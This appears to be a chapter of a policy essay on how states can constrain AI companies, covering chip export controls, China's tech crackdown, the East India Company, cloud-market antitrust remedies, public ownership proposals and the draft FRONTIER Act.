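The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how a state can use a company on its own territory to coerce people far beyond its borders. Economic networks consist of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, so small early advantages grow until most of the traffic passes through a few hubs. Leaving a hub is hard because a bank that moves to another system gains little unless many others move too. Companies build hubs to save money or gain market power, but whichever state has jurisdiction over the hubs can also use them for coercion.

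A state can use this lever to watch others or to exclude them. Farrell and Newman call the power to watch the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one person can observe everyone else. They call the power to exclude the chokepoint effect. Both appear in the history of SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. After the attacks of September 2001, as Lawfare recounts, US agencies used SWIFT's data to find organisations that were funding terrorists. In 2012 the United States and Europe made SWIFT cut off Iranian banks.

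To control a hub, a state needs laws and agencies suited to the purpose as well as jurisdiction. Farrell and Newman contrast SWIFT with the internet, where the United States could require American companies to hand over information but had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut other countries off. A country can therefore have little control over a dominant firm based there if its legislature never gave anyone the authority.

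The theory also implies that market concentration can help governments regulate. A near-monopoly makes it easier for a firm to resist a government, but if the government can command the firm, a single order covers nearly the whole market. Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a chokepoint requires a near-monopoly, not just market leadership. His examples are the dollar, which is on one side of nearly 90 percent of foreign exchange transactions; Nvidia, which has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips; and China, which refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths.

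### Export controls on AI chips

US controls on AI chips are the fullest test of this theory in the AI industry. No state hosts the entire chip supply chain, but the United States and its allies host most of the steps that are hard to replace.

| Step | Who does it | Which state has the hold |
|---|---|---|
| Refining rare earths | Mostly Chinese companies | China |
| Making chip-production equipment | ASML in the Netherlands, and American and Japanese companies | The United States and its allies |
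| Designing the chips | Mainly Nvidia | The United States |
| Manufacturing them | Mainly TSMC | Taiwan, with US rules on what TSMC may export |
| Running data centres | Operators in many countries | The host country, and the United States through chip licences |

Bradford estimates that American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and Chinese companies 10 percent. She warns that the US hold over the equipment would weaken if Washington fell out with its allies.

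The United States began restricting the sale of advanced chips to China in 2022. Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. The requirement covers shipments to any country outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of a group of listed countries, including China, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

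Nvidia was worth $4.5 trillion in January 2026, but it still needed the US government's permission to sell advanced chips in China. It pressed for approval to sell its Blackwell chips there and never got it. It had more success with Hopper, an older generation. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

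In November, Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China, although the US government still allowed the sales. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had argued loudest for selling to China, had left as chief executive the week before. Nvidia may have expected stricter rules and yielded to a government before receiving an order, but nothing it has published confirms this.

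The controls have had gaps from the beginning. Some buyers say they want the chips for one country, then forward them to China. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes a case in which US prosecutors say smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers. Chinese companies could also rent computing power in countries such as Malaysia without importing any chips. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions that advanced Nvidia chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, which suggest that developers trained them on banned Blackwell hardware.

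On 16 November 2026 BIS issued an interim rule restricting the rental of computing power. An exporter now needs a licence if a data centre anywhere will give companies from the listed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates it with about 330 more advanced chips. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies.

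The threshold applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators would apparently have 7,000 without any operator crossing the threshold. Officials can prevent this only if they know who the customers are, so the rule makes data centres and exporters investigate who owns their customers. The government can restrict access to the chips, but it still relies on companies to tell it who is using them.

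The controls have partly succeeded in limiting China's access to chips. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China". Yet in January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's leading ones at a fraction of their cost. The controls therefore did not stop China from competing, although R1 cannot show how much further DeepSeek would have got with unrestricted supplies.

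The case is limited as evidence about regulation. Customs officers can count chips, and the government wants to slow a rival country. Model testing is harder to observe, and a rule on how American developers do it would burden companies that the government regards as assets in that rivalry. The Straits Times also connects Trump's approval of the Hopper sales with his strong personal relationship with Huang. The government was also divided, which may mean that a firm needs to win over only one department. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had slowed stricter controls, and Commerce pointed out that the Treasury and the National Security Council were behind the November rule.

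Other states can also use their own chokepoints. Henry Farrell writes in *The Weaponized World Economy* that the United States is now discovering what it is like to have chokepoints used against it. China has responded to American restrictions by limiting exports of raw materials. A government that fears such retaliation may soften its controls even if firms have no power to block them. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused a rule that had extended controls to the affiliates of listed companies.

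### China's campaign against its platform companies

China's government has gone further against its technology companies than any Western government. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was to start. In April 2021, they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position. According to Daugirdas, the 2021 crackdown wiped out a trillion dollars of Chinese technology companies' market value. She quotes the writer Dan Wang, who thinks the government wanted both to regulate the industry and to crush a centre of power that could threaten the state's sovereignty.

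The companies had enormous wealth, huge numbers of users and a central place in Chinese commerce, but they still could not refuse. They could not win over an opposition party or count on an independent court to overrule the regulators. They also could not leave, because most of their customers were in China.

The loss in market value was more than 350 times Alibaba's fine. Investors were evidently pricing in much more than the penalty, such as lower future profits and the risk of another intervention. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a trillion dollars of value corresponds to expected profits of about $50 billion a year. Shareholders' losses are not the same as lost output. If merchants paid lower fees because Alibaba had less market power, part of the shareholders' loss was the merchants' gain. But the figure leaves out companies that nobody founded because the risk had become too great.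 Share prices also respond to interest rates and the wider economy, so the campaign may not account for the whole trillion.

China's campaign against its technology firms shows that a determined home state can subdue even very large companies. It is less useful as a guide for democracies, where companies can sue, fund candidates and appeal to voters. The lack of legal limits that made the campaign effective would also let a government punish a company for reasons unrelated to public safety.

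### The East India Company

The English East India Company is harder to reconcile with the view that states keep the upper hand, because it had an army. The Crown chartered it in 1600 as a trading company. The Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda describes how it came to mint coins, run courts and command about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. Those soldiers swore loyalty to the company instead of the Crown. In 1765 it won the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and it raised them during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people.

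The company also had influence in Parliament. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held its shares or received payments from it, so many of the people who could have restrained it stood to lose money by doing so.

Parliament still took away the company's powers, but slowly. An act of 1773 brought its rule in India under limited supervision, and another in 1784 gave a government board control over its political decisions. The company lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its trading business in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Britain nationalised it, and in 1858 the Crown took over its territory and army.

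Those who think that states prevail can point out that the East India Company never turned its army on Britain, even though that army was larger than Britain's. Its directors, shareholders and the source of its charter were all in London, and it would have lost all three in a war with Parliament. A firm with no soldiers has even less chance of defying its home state by force.

Opponents of this view can reply that Britain took 93 years to nationalise the East India Company after it gained the right to tax Bengal, and that it took a rebellion to bring this about. The famine came within the first five years. If AI progresses as fast as Cotra fears, a government that needs decades and a disaster before it acts will be too late. The company was also weaker against Britain, its home state, than against its hosts, the rulers of Bengal, who lost their revenues to it. Nationalisation replaced a foreign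 company with a foreign government, so it did not restore Indian self-rule.

### Why home states have more leverage than host states

A host state can take from a firm only what the firm has or earns there. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $20 billion a year, including $1 billion from a small country and $5 billion from a large bloc such as the European Union. A rule that costs $2 billion a year to obey would drive the developer out of the small country, where it would lose $1 billion a year by staying. It would comply with the same rule in the bloc, because it would still earn $3 billion a year there. The home state has more leverage, because a developer that left would also lose its main assets, and the government could stop it from taking its chips with it.

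Bradford cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who once suggested that the company might not offer its products in the European Union because of the bloc's regulations, then withdrew the threat a few days later. She concludes that OpenAI's sovereignty amounts to the freedom to stay out of a market whose rules it dislikes. That freedom gives the company considerable leverage over a small country, but much less over a bloc with hundreds of millions of customers.

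Large host markets can shape what firms do elsewhere. Training a separate model for each region is expensive, so it may be cheaper for a developer to follow the strictest rules everywhere. Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. The saving disappears if the developer can meet a rule by adjusting only the local product, for example by adding a notice or switching off a feature.

Some countries that only host the developers are home to a company the developers need. The Netherlands, for example, has no leading frontier developer, but it has ASML. Hosting data centres also gives a government something to inspect. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. But the United States can decide which chips reach those data centres, so Malaysia's leverage over them depends partly on US decisions.

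States with leverage over AI firms, however, are often unwilling to use it. The home state collects the firm's taxes, counts on it in a war and takes pride in its success, so it has reasons to leave the firm alone. Bradford observes that the American industry has so far avoided binding regulation by presenting itself as indispensable in the race with China, and that legislators find this persuasive. The European Union has been more willing to regulate, but it too is now simplifying its AI rules for the sake of growth. A host state that does act may face opposition from both the firm and the United States, which increasingly uses economic pressure to make Europeans adopt its position.

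### When firms and states strengthen each other

Singh and Reuel think the usual picture of a contest between AI companies and states is misleading, because one side's gain need not be the other's loss. They sort relations between the two by who acts and by whether the action strengthens or weakens the other party, and they give a case for each of the four combinations.

| Who acts | Strengthens the other | Weakens the other |
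|---|---|---|
| State | The second Trump administration removes rules and backs data-centre construction | The European Union regulates digital services, digital markets and AI |
| Company | DeepSeek supports Chinese surveillance and censorship | Meta's platforms spread foreign political manipulation |

Governments can use political, economic and technical means to weaken or strengthen an AI company. They can weaken it by regulating it, fining it or denying it computing power. They can also strengthen it by shielding it from antitrust law, subsidising it or giving it priority access to chips and energy.

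Treating firms and states only as rivals would hide the danger in the left-hand column, which is the fusion of the two that Bremmer fears. In that fusion, a government protects its national champion, the champion extends the government's reach, and neither has much reason to accept an independent check. Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI safety soon after returning to office, and OpenAI and Google asked his administration to relax copyright restrictions on training data. In China, developers have built DeepSeek's models into hundreds of products and government services, including surveillance systems that report to the security services. The models also censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

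The Chinese case is stronger than the American one. DeepSeek's outputs must by law align with "core socialist values", so it serves the state partly out of obedience. For the United States, Singh and Reuel rely heavily on Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure by 2029. They describe it once as an investment by the Department of Energy and later as a public-private partnership that includes OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The difference matters because a government that pays for data centres can attach conditions to the money and has more to withdraw than one that only lends its support.

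Meta is a poor example of a company undermining a government. Russian operatives used Facebook to influence the 2016 American election, but a foreign state was responsible for that, and Singh and Reuel concede that they cannot tell whether such companies undermine governments on purpose. Russia banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022 because they carried dissent that the Kremlin could not control. The ban is a good example of a host state's power to exclude a firm, and of how a government may use that power to suppress dissent.

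Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no measure of how much power either side gains or loses. Their scheme counts a subsidy and a seizure as one action each, so it cannot show who is ahead. Their cases come from a few great powers, mostly between 2023 and 2025, and offer little evidence about countries that neither build frontier models nor buy enough to have bargaining power. One policy can also fit several categories. Export controls cost Nvidia sales in China, but they may help the American developers that compete with Chinese ones for customers and chips.

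They also leave out long-term effects. A surveillance system that strengthens the state at first may leave the police dependent on its supplier ten years later.

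## The view that ownership must change

A government that depends on a few AI companies will hesitate to punish them, whatever its laws allow. Some writers conclude that conduct rules, such as a duty to test models or report accidents, will stay weak while so few owners hold so much of the industry. They want to change who owns the companies as well. One way is to split the companies, so that nobody owns both a developer and the services that competing developers need. Another is for the public to own part or all of them.

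Most of these writers would keep conduct rules too. Lina Khan, the law professor who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, argued in an autumn 2026 essay against letting AI companies police themselves. She points to Meta, which began to oversee its own behaviour around 2018. Almost a decade later, jury trials revealed that it had concealed evidence that its products seriously harmed children and teenagers. Khan would start by enforcing the laws on product liability, negligence and consumer protection that already apply to AI companies, if necessary against executives personally. She also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and a break-up of the largest AI companies, though she does not say where to divide them. The break-up is meant to prevent the conflicts of interest that arise when one dominant company controls a critical technology, its inputs and its distribution.

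### Why cloud computing is the main target

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the industry into four layers, each dependent on those below it: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud layer and also sell products in the layers above, so many developers rent their computing power from a competitor.

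A cloud owner can charge other developers more than its own, or give its own products earlier access to better technology. It can also copy a customer's product, as several firms accuse Amazon's cloud business of doing. Long contracts and fees for moving data out make it expensive for the customer to leave. Investors who expect such treatment may never fund the customer. Venture capitalists call the area around a dominant company's products the "kill zone".

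The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that the cloud owners profit whichever developer wins, because someone has to pay for the computing behind every chatbot answer. More efficient models may not change this if people respond by using AI much more. New cloud companies are not always independent. CoreWeave presented itself as a way around the shortage of computing power, but its accounts showed before it went public that almost all its sales came from large technology companies such as Microsoft.

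All this hurts rival developers, but it affects a government's power to regulate less directly. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that firms turn economic power into political power through lobbying. They add that a dominant seller has little reason to fix a biased or inaccurate product, such as a facial recognition system, if the police have no alternative. They don't claim that competition would certainly fix such faults. A government may benefit most from competition when it is itself the customer and could switch suppliers.

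### One cloud owner and one rival developer

Suppose a cloud company rents out chips and also sells its own AI model. The chip time needed to answer a thousand requests costs the company $4, and it charges outside developers $10 for it. One developer has an equally good model, and both sellers spend another $3 per thousand requests on staff and other costs. The developer loses money if it charges less than $13. The cloud company's total cost is $7, so it can charge $12, earn $5 and take the developer's customers. This is called a price squeeze, and it can harm a developer that is just as efficient as the cloud company.

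**Structural separation** forbids one company from owning both businesses. The Hepburn Act of 1906 applied this idea to American railroads by barring them from carrying commodities from companies in which they held a stake. Here the cloud company would have to sell its model business. The new owner would pay $10 for chip time, as the developer does, and the cloud company would gain nothing by favouring either. Narechania and Sitaraman like this rule because it is easy to enforce, as any company in the forbidden business has broken it. But customers might pay more at first. The cheapest model now sells for $12 but would cost $13 to provide after separation, which does not by itself lower the $10 charge.

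**An equal-access duty** lets the company keep both businesses but makes it treat all customers alike, usually at published prices. The cloud company would have to bill its own model division $10. On paper, the division would lose $1 on every thousand requests it sold at $12. The cloud division would make $6 on the same requests, so the company would still make $5 and could keep squeezing the developer. To stop the squeeze, a regulator would have to make the model division cover its costs or set the charge for chip time. At a regulated charge of $5, the developer's cost would fall to $8.

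The regulator would also need to check that the company's own division did not get newer chips or a shorter wait. It would depend partly on complaints from customers, who may be afraid to report a company they rely on. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore think equal access may be a weaker remedy for self-favouring than separation. They still want both, because a cloud company with no model of its own could still refuse some developers or overcharge them all.

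**Merger control** applies when companies combine. If the cloud company tried to buy the developer, an authority could block the purchase or attach conditions, but it could not use merger control against a model the cloud company had built itself. The numerical test in the US guidelines also suits this kind of deal poorly. A cloud company with no model of its own could buy a developer without changing the concentration index in either market, so the presumption of harm would not apply.

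**Interoperability rules** make different companies' systems work together. Telephone customers, for example, can keep their number when they change provider because regulators required it. In AI, a common software interface would let an application switch between models, and shared technical standards would let a developer move between clouds. Suppose another cloud charges $8 for the same chip time and the developer handles 100 billion requests a year. Moving would save it $200 million a year, so a move that costs $300 million would take 18 months to pay off. If interoperability cut the cost to $50 million, it would take three months, and the threat to leave might be enough to bring the price down. The developer can't move, or credibly threaten to, if the other cloud has no spare chips.

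**A public provider of computing** would compete with the private ones. If a government cloud offered the chip time for $6, the developer's cost would be $9, and the private company would lose customers if it charged much more. But if the public cloud could meet only a tenth of demand, most customers would still have to pay the private price. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that the National AI Research Resource, a US plan to give researchers access to computing, could end up buying it from the dominant cloud companies. They also suggest a cooperative research cloud owned by universities, nonprofits and government.

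Real arrangements are harder to separate than this example because a cloud company may influence a developer without owning it. According to the AI Now Institute, in early 2025 Microsoft was entitled to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue and had access to its intellectual property. Microsoft's cloud was also the only one to offer the interface through which other companies' software used OpenAI's models. A ban on joint ownership alone would not affect such contracts. To cover them as well, lawmakers would have to define how much influence is too much, and the law would lose some of the simplicity that makes separation attractive.

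Narechania and Sitaraman would not separate every layer. Chips and cloud services may work better when one company designs both, and it is hard to distinguish the company's technical reasons for integration from its commercial ones. For those two layers, they suggest relying on the other tools and holding off on separation.

### Why they prefer rules set in advance

American antitrust law might not help the developer in the example. Competing internet providers once sued AT&T for charging them high prices for wholesale access while charging its own retail customers little. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because AT&T had no duty to sell them wholesale access. A developer that accused a cloud company of selling below cost would have to show that the company was likely to recover its losses later. The court has also been sceptical of the doctrine that a monopolist must share a facility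 that competitors cannot do without.

Even a strong case takes years and binds only the company that lost it. The agencies have limited money, and private firms may not want to sue a company that supplies them. By the time a court rules, customers may be locked in and competitors gone. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. A court found in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly, and in September 2025 the judge set the remedies but refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The AI Now Institute notes that while the remedies were pending, Google built its Gemini model into search, giving millions of users access to it.

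Narechania and Sitaraman dispute the usual objection that AI changes too fast for anyone to write good rules in advance. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators know too little about a new technology to act early, and once they know enough, the industry is strong enough to stop them. They also argue that the structure of the industry changes much more slowly than its products. This is convincing for chips and cloud computing but less so for models, where a regulator who designed rules in 2023 around OpenAI's lead would have seen that lead disappear within about a year.

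### What competition authorities have done

Authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union have examined many of the partnerships between cloud companies and developers, with little effect on ownership. In January 2025, a staff report by the FTC (2025) described Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, but it required nothing of the companies. Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency's 2026 investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others concerns possible harm to consumers rather than the partnerships. The agency has subpoenaed documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

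Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff counted as a merger, but cleared the deal. The decision still matters because it means a company cannot escape review just by hiring a team instead of buying the firm. In March 2025 the authority found that it had no power to review the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. It had already reached a similar result on Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The European Commission stopped looking at the Inflection deal in September 2024, after the EU's highest court narrowed the Commission's power to review mergers that national authorities could not review themselves.

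The European authorities have gone further on cloud computing, where they are using rules set in advance. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, obliges cloud companies to help customers switch and, as adopted, ends switching fees from January 2027. In July 2025 a British inquiry recommended that the competition authority consider special rules for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. In November 2025 the Commission began to investigate whether the same two businesses should come under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on very large platforms. These measures correspond to interoperability and equal access, and none would make a cloud company give up its models.

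### Whether a break-up would make AI less safe

Cotra objected that keeping several developers level with one another creates a close race, which leaves each less time for safety. A break-up might have this effect if it helped more companies reach the frontier. It could also cut a developer off from funding that doesn't depend on quick returns. Google can pay for Gemini out of its advertising profits, but an independent Gemini company would have to earn the money or raise it from investors. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists limited cash reserves among the pressures that make companies rush to release their systems.

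More developers would also mean more companies to watch. A supervisor with $100 million a year could spend $20 million on each of five developers but only $10 million on each of ten, though it could check more companies' accounts against one another. Separating cloud computing from models would have neither effect immediately, because Google's model business would still be a single developer. The number of developers would rise only if fairer access to computing attracted new ones.

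Supporters of a break-up can reply that the developers are already racing under the present ownership, so concentration has not made them cautious. They can add that mandatory testing would keep a company from getting ahead by skipping safety work. This is a good answer if the testing works, but it makes the case for a break-up depend on conduct rules, and the weakness of those rules was a reason for proposing a break-up.

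Separation would also leave some of the most powerful developers as large as before. By autumn 2026 OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and no cloud company owned it outright. Ending Microsoft's claims on its revenue and technology might make it stronger. The remedy is much better suited to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which combine cloud computing with models of their own, than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

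The law also has to pass, and Khan describes a Congress in which even popular bipartisan bills fail and courts that go easy on corporate lawbreaking. A government like that would struggle to break up companies worth trillions of dollars. The best reply is that supervision needs political will every year, whereas a separation needs much less once it is complete. Its supporters have to win one very hard political fight and then keep the companies from merging again.

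### Government stakes in AI companies

Public ownership has had support from politicians who agree on little else. In June 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) describes Altman's proposal that the leading AI companies each give the government a 5 percent stake. Nothing had come of it by the autumn, when Trump told *TIME* only that he "might" invest. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that in July a person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the administration.

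At the valuation OpenAI was seeking, 5 percent of the company would be worth $70 billion. That stake would bring the government income but little control. In 2025 the US government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel and received no board seat. A small stake could even weaken regulation. If a strict safety rule reduced a company's value by $100 billion, a government with 5 percent would lose $5 billion.

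Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger share. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes his bill, under which the largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in stock to a public fund. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) explains that the fund could pay dividends to citizens and support housing and other public needs. Sanders argues that AI draws on the work of millions of people whom the companies never paid. According to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*, he also believes the government could regulate the companies more easily if the public owned half of them.

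He may be right if the shares carry votes. A regulator has to show that a company broke a rule, while an owner with half the votes can block directors it does not trust and refuse a plan without proving anything. But the conflict of interest would be ten times as large as with a 5 percent stake. The same safety rule would cost the fund $50 billion, so citizens who receive dividends might oppose it. If the founders kept shares with extra votes, the public could own half the company's value and still be outvoted.

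The government could also hold power over a company without a claim on its profits. In the steelmaker U.S. Steel, it has a "golden share", which lets it veto certain decisions. A golden share in an AI developer might let the government block the release of a new model or the transfer of its weights abroad. The government would lose no dividends by using the veto, but the company would have a strong reason to please whoever controlled the veto.

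Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, opposes government stakes and nationalisation. In BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes in AI firms*, he says the government should not involve itself in some of the country's largest businesses. He would rather hold companies responsible under existing law when their products fail. Khan also wants to enforce existing law, but Michael sees little need for anything more.

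### Nationalisation and an allied project

Nationalisation would make the state the sole owner. By September 2026 the idea had reached Italy, where the Five Star Movement called for state-run AI to protect public institutions from the power of large technology companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) objects that the party was confusing two aims, since a country can keep its data under its own law and verify the systems it uses by buying from domestic private companies, without running AI itself.

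Il Foglio also quotes Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, who thinks OpenAI and Anthropic began to welcome government involvement because they face expensive lawsuits, for example over copyright, and growing competition from open-weight models. A state that took over a developer might well take over its debts and the legal claims against it too. But Il Foglio notes that neither Altman nor Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for nationalisation, and Karp's company has commercial interests in the outcome.

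Belfield considers a full state takeover very unlikely in the United States. The government would have to either pay the market price, which would run into trillions of dollars, or expropriate the owners and face years of opposition in court. It has also had little practice in recent decades at running large industrial projects. He proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. The companies could still profit from frontier AI, giving them a reason to take part willingly.

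He models the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States led, allies shared the cost and private contractors did the work. The partnership would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a data centre in the United States and train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, it would repeat the process with each new generation of chips, about every one to two years. It would sell access to the model or pass it to licensed organisations in the participating countries.

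Private developers could remain in business, and no law would forbid them to train frontier models. But chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership, while other companies would get the older generation. Governments would thus use their control of the chip supply to move the most advanced training into a single project.

Belfield compares this plan with projects run by companies or by the United States alone. He ranks the three on each of seven properties, with 1 as the best:

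| Property | Companies | United States alone | United States and allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely accepted as legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks are one researcher's judgements and do not show how large the differences are. The allied project comes first on five properties but last on feasibility, without which the others do not matter. It has probably become less feasible since 2024, as the United States has put more economic pressure on its European allies. The comparison also leaves out the option that Narechania and Sitaraman want, an industry of separated companies under public rules.

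### What happens to the concentrated power

Belfield acknowledges that his plan would reduce the number of frontier projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". A single project would end the race among the participating companies and could delay a model without losing customers to a competitor. But it would put all the most capable systems under one management. If that management chose a bad approach to training, nobody else at the frontier would be trying a different one. A government that controlled the project could also use it against its own citizens, which is why Belfield ranks a purely national project last.

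He replies that rising costs are already concentrating the industry and that a public project would at least answer to elected governments. Courts and Congress would oversee it, and allies would need to know enough about its plans to object to them. These safeguards would be weakest if corporate and state power merged, as Bremmer fears.

The allies' influence is also uncertain. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions and the others to be content with consultation. They could threaten to leave and take essential resources with them, such as ASML's machines or TSMC's factories. But he doubts that this threat would be credible coming from East Asian countries that rely on American protection against China.

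In the same paper, Belfield describes a technical safeguard that could give allies more say. Chipmakers could design chips to start a large training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic keys. If allied governments held some of the keys, the United States could not train a new model in secret, and the allies could veto a training run. Belfield expects Washington to accept only consultation, however, and engineers would first have to develop the feature and build it into new chips.

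Public ownership would also leave the state supervising itself, a problem that a break-up does not create. The United States had this arrangement for nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted and regulated the industry. A public AI project would need a similar division from the start, with inspectors who do not report to the people responsible for its success.

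## The view that government should supervise the largest developers

Government supervision would leave AI companies in private hands and have a public body check how they build and use their models. Supporters see the industry's concentration as an advantage because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. One small agency could get to know all of them, and its rules would not have to apply to the thousands of businesses that only use AI. These large developers are also easy to identify because they spend billions of dollars on chips and data centres, though they may be hard to control.

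### The plan of 2023

Much of the later debate follows a plan that AI policy researchers published within a year of ChatGPT's release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave three reasons for regulating frontier models in particular. A model can have dangerous abilities that its developer did not expect. Once many people use it, the developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Models can also spread quickly, which lets people get around safeguards. A single check before release would not address all three problems, so the plan covers development, release and the period afterwards.

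Companies, officials and outside experts would write safety standards and keep revising them. Developers would register and report to regulators, who would otherwise learn little about models still in development. To enforce the standards, an authority could punish companies that break them, or the government could require a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps even to develop one. A licensing rule would make a company wait for the authority's approval, whereas an ordinary rule lets it go ahead until the authority finds a violation.

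The proposed standards would make developers assess a model's risks, let outside experts examine it, and base the decision to release it on the results. If new information turned up after release, they would have to repeat the assessment. For more capable future models, Anderljung and colleagues also suggested avoiding large jumps in ability from one model to the next.

They admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law, because it depended on whether the model could have sufficiently dangerous abilities. As a start, they suggested looking at models trained with very large amounts of computing power. They also warned that regulators could stifle innovation or fall behind the technology. Several of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so people from the industry helped design its supervision from the beginning, though that doesn't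 make the plan wrong.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* would turn much of this plan into American law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House in July 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Larger developers have more duties, and each tier in the table also has the duties of the tiers listed above it.

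| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained a frontier model or started to | Publish a report on each new model it releases; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | One that over the past 36 months had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; normally report every three months on risks from internal use |
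| Very large frontier developer | One that over the past 36 months had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment |

Registration is weaker than the licence that Anderljung and colleagues discussed. Under the bill, a large developer may not build or run a frontier model without a current statement on file that names its main owners, but the government cannot reject a statement that is complete and truthful.

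The safety framework describes how the developer will look for catastrophic risks, decide whether to release a model or use it internally, and protect its weights from theft. The bill therefore covers internal deployment, the blind spot that worries Cotra. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon, commits a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The bill does not cover a company's power over customers or governments unless that power leads to such an incident.

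### Audits and licensed verifiers

The annual auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework. If the framework requires the company to test whether each model can help someone make biological weapons, and the company uses a test that is far too easy to pass, the auditor could still report full compliance. The verification organisation has the harder job of judging whether the framework, and the company's safeguards in general, are good enough.

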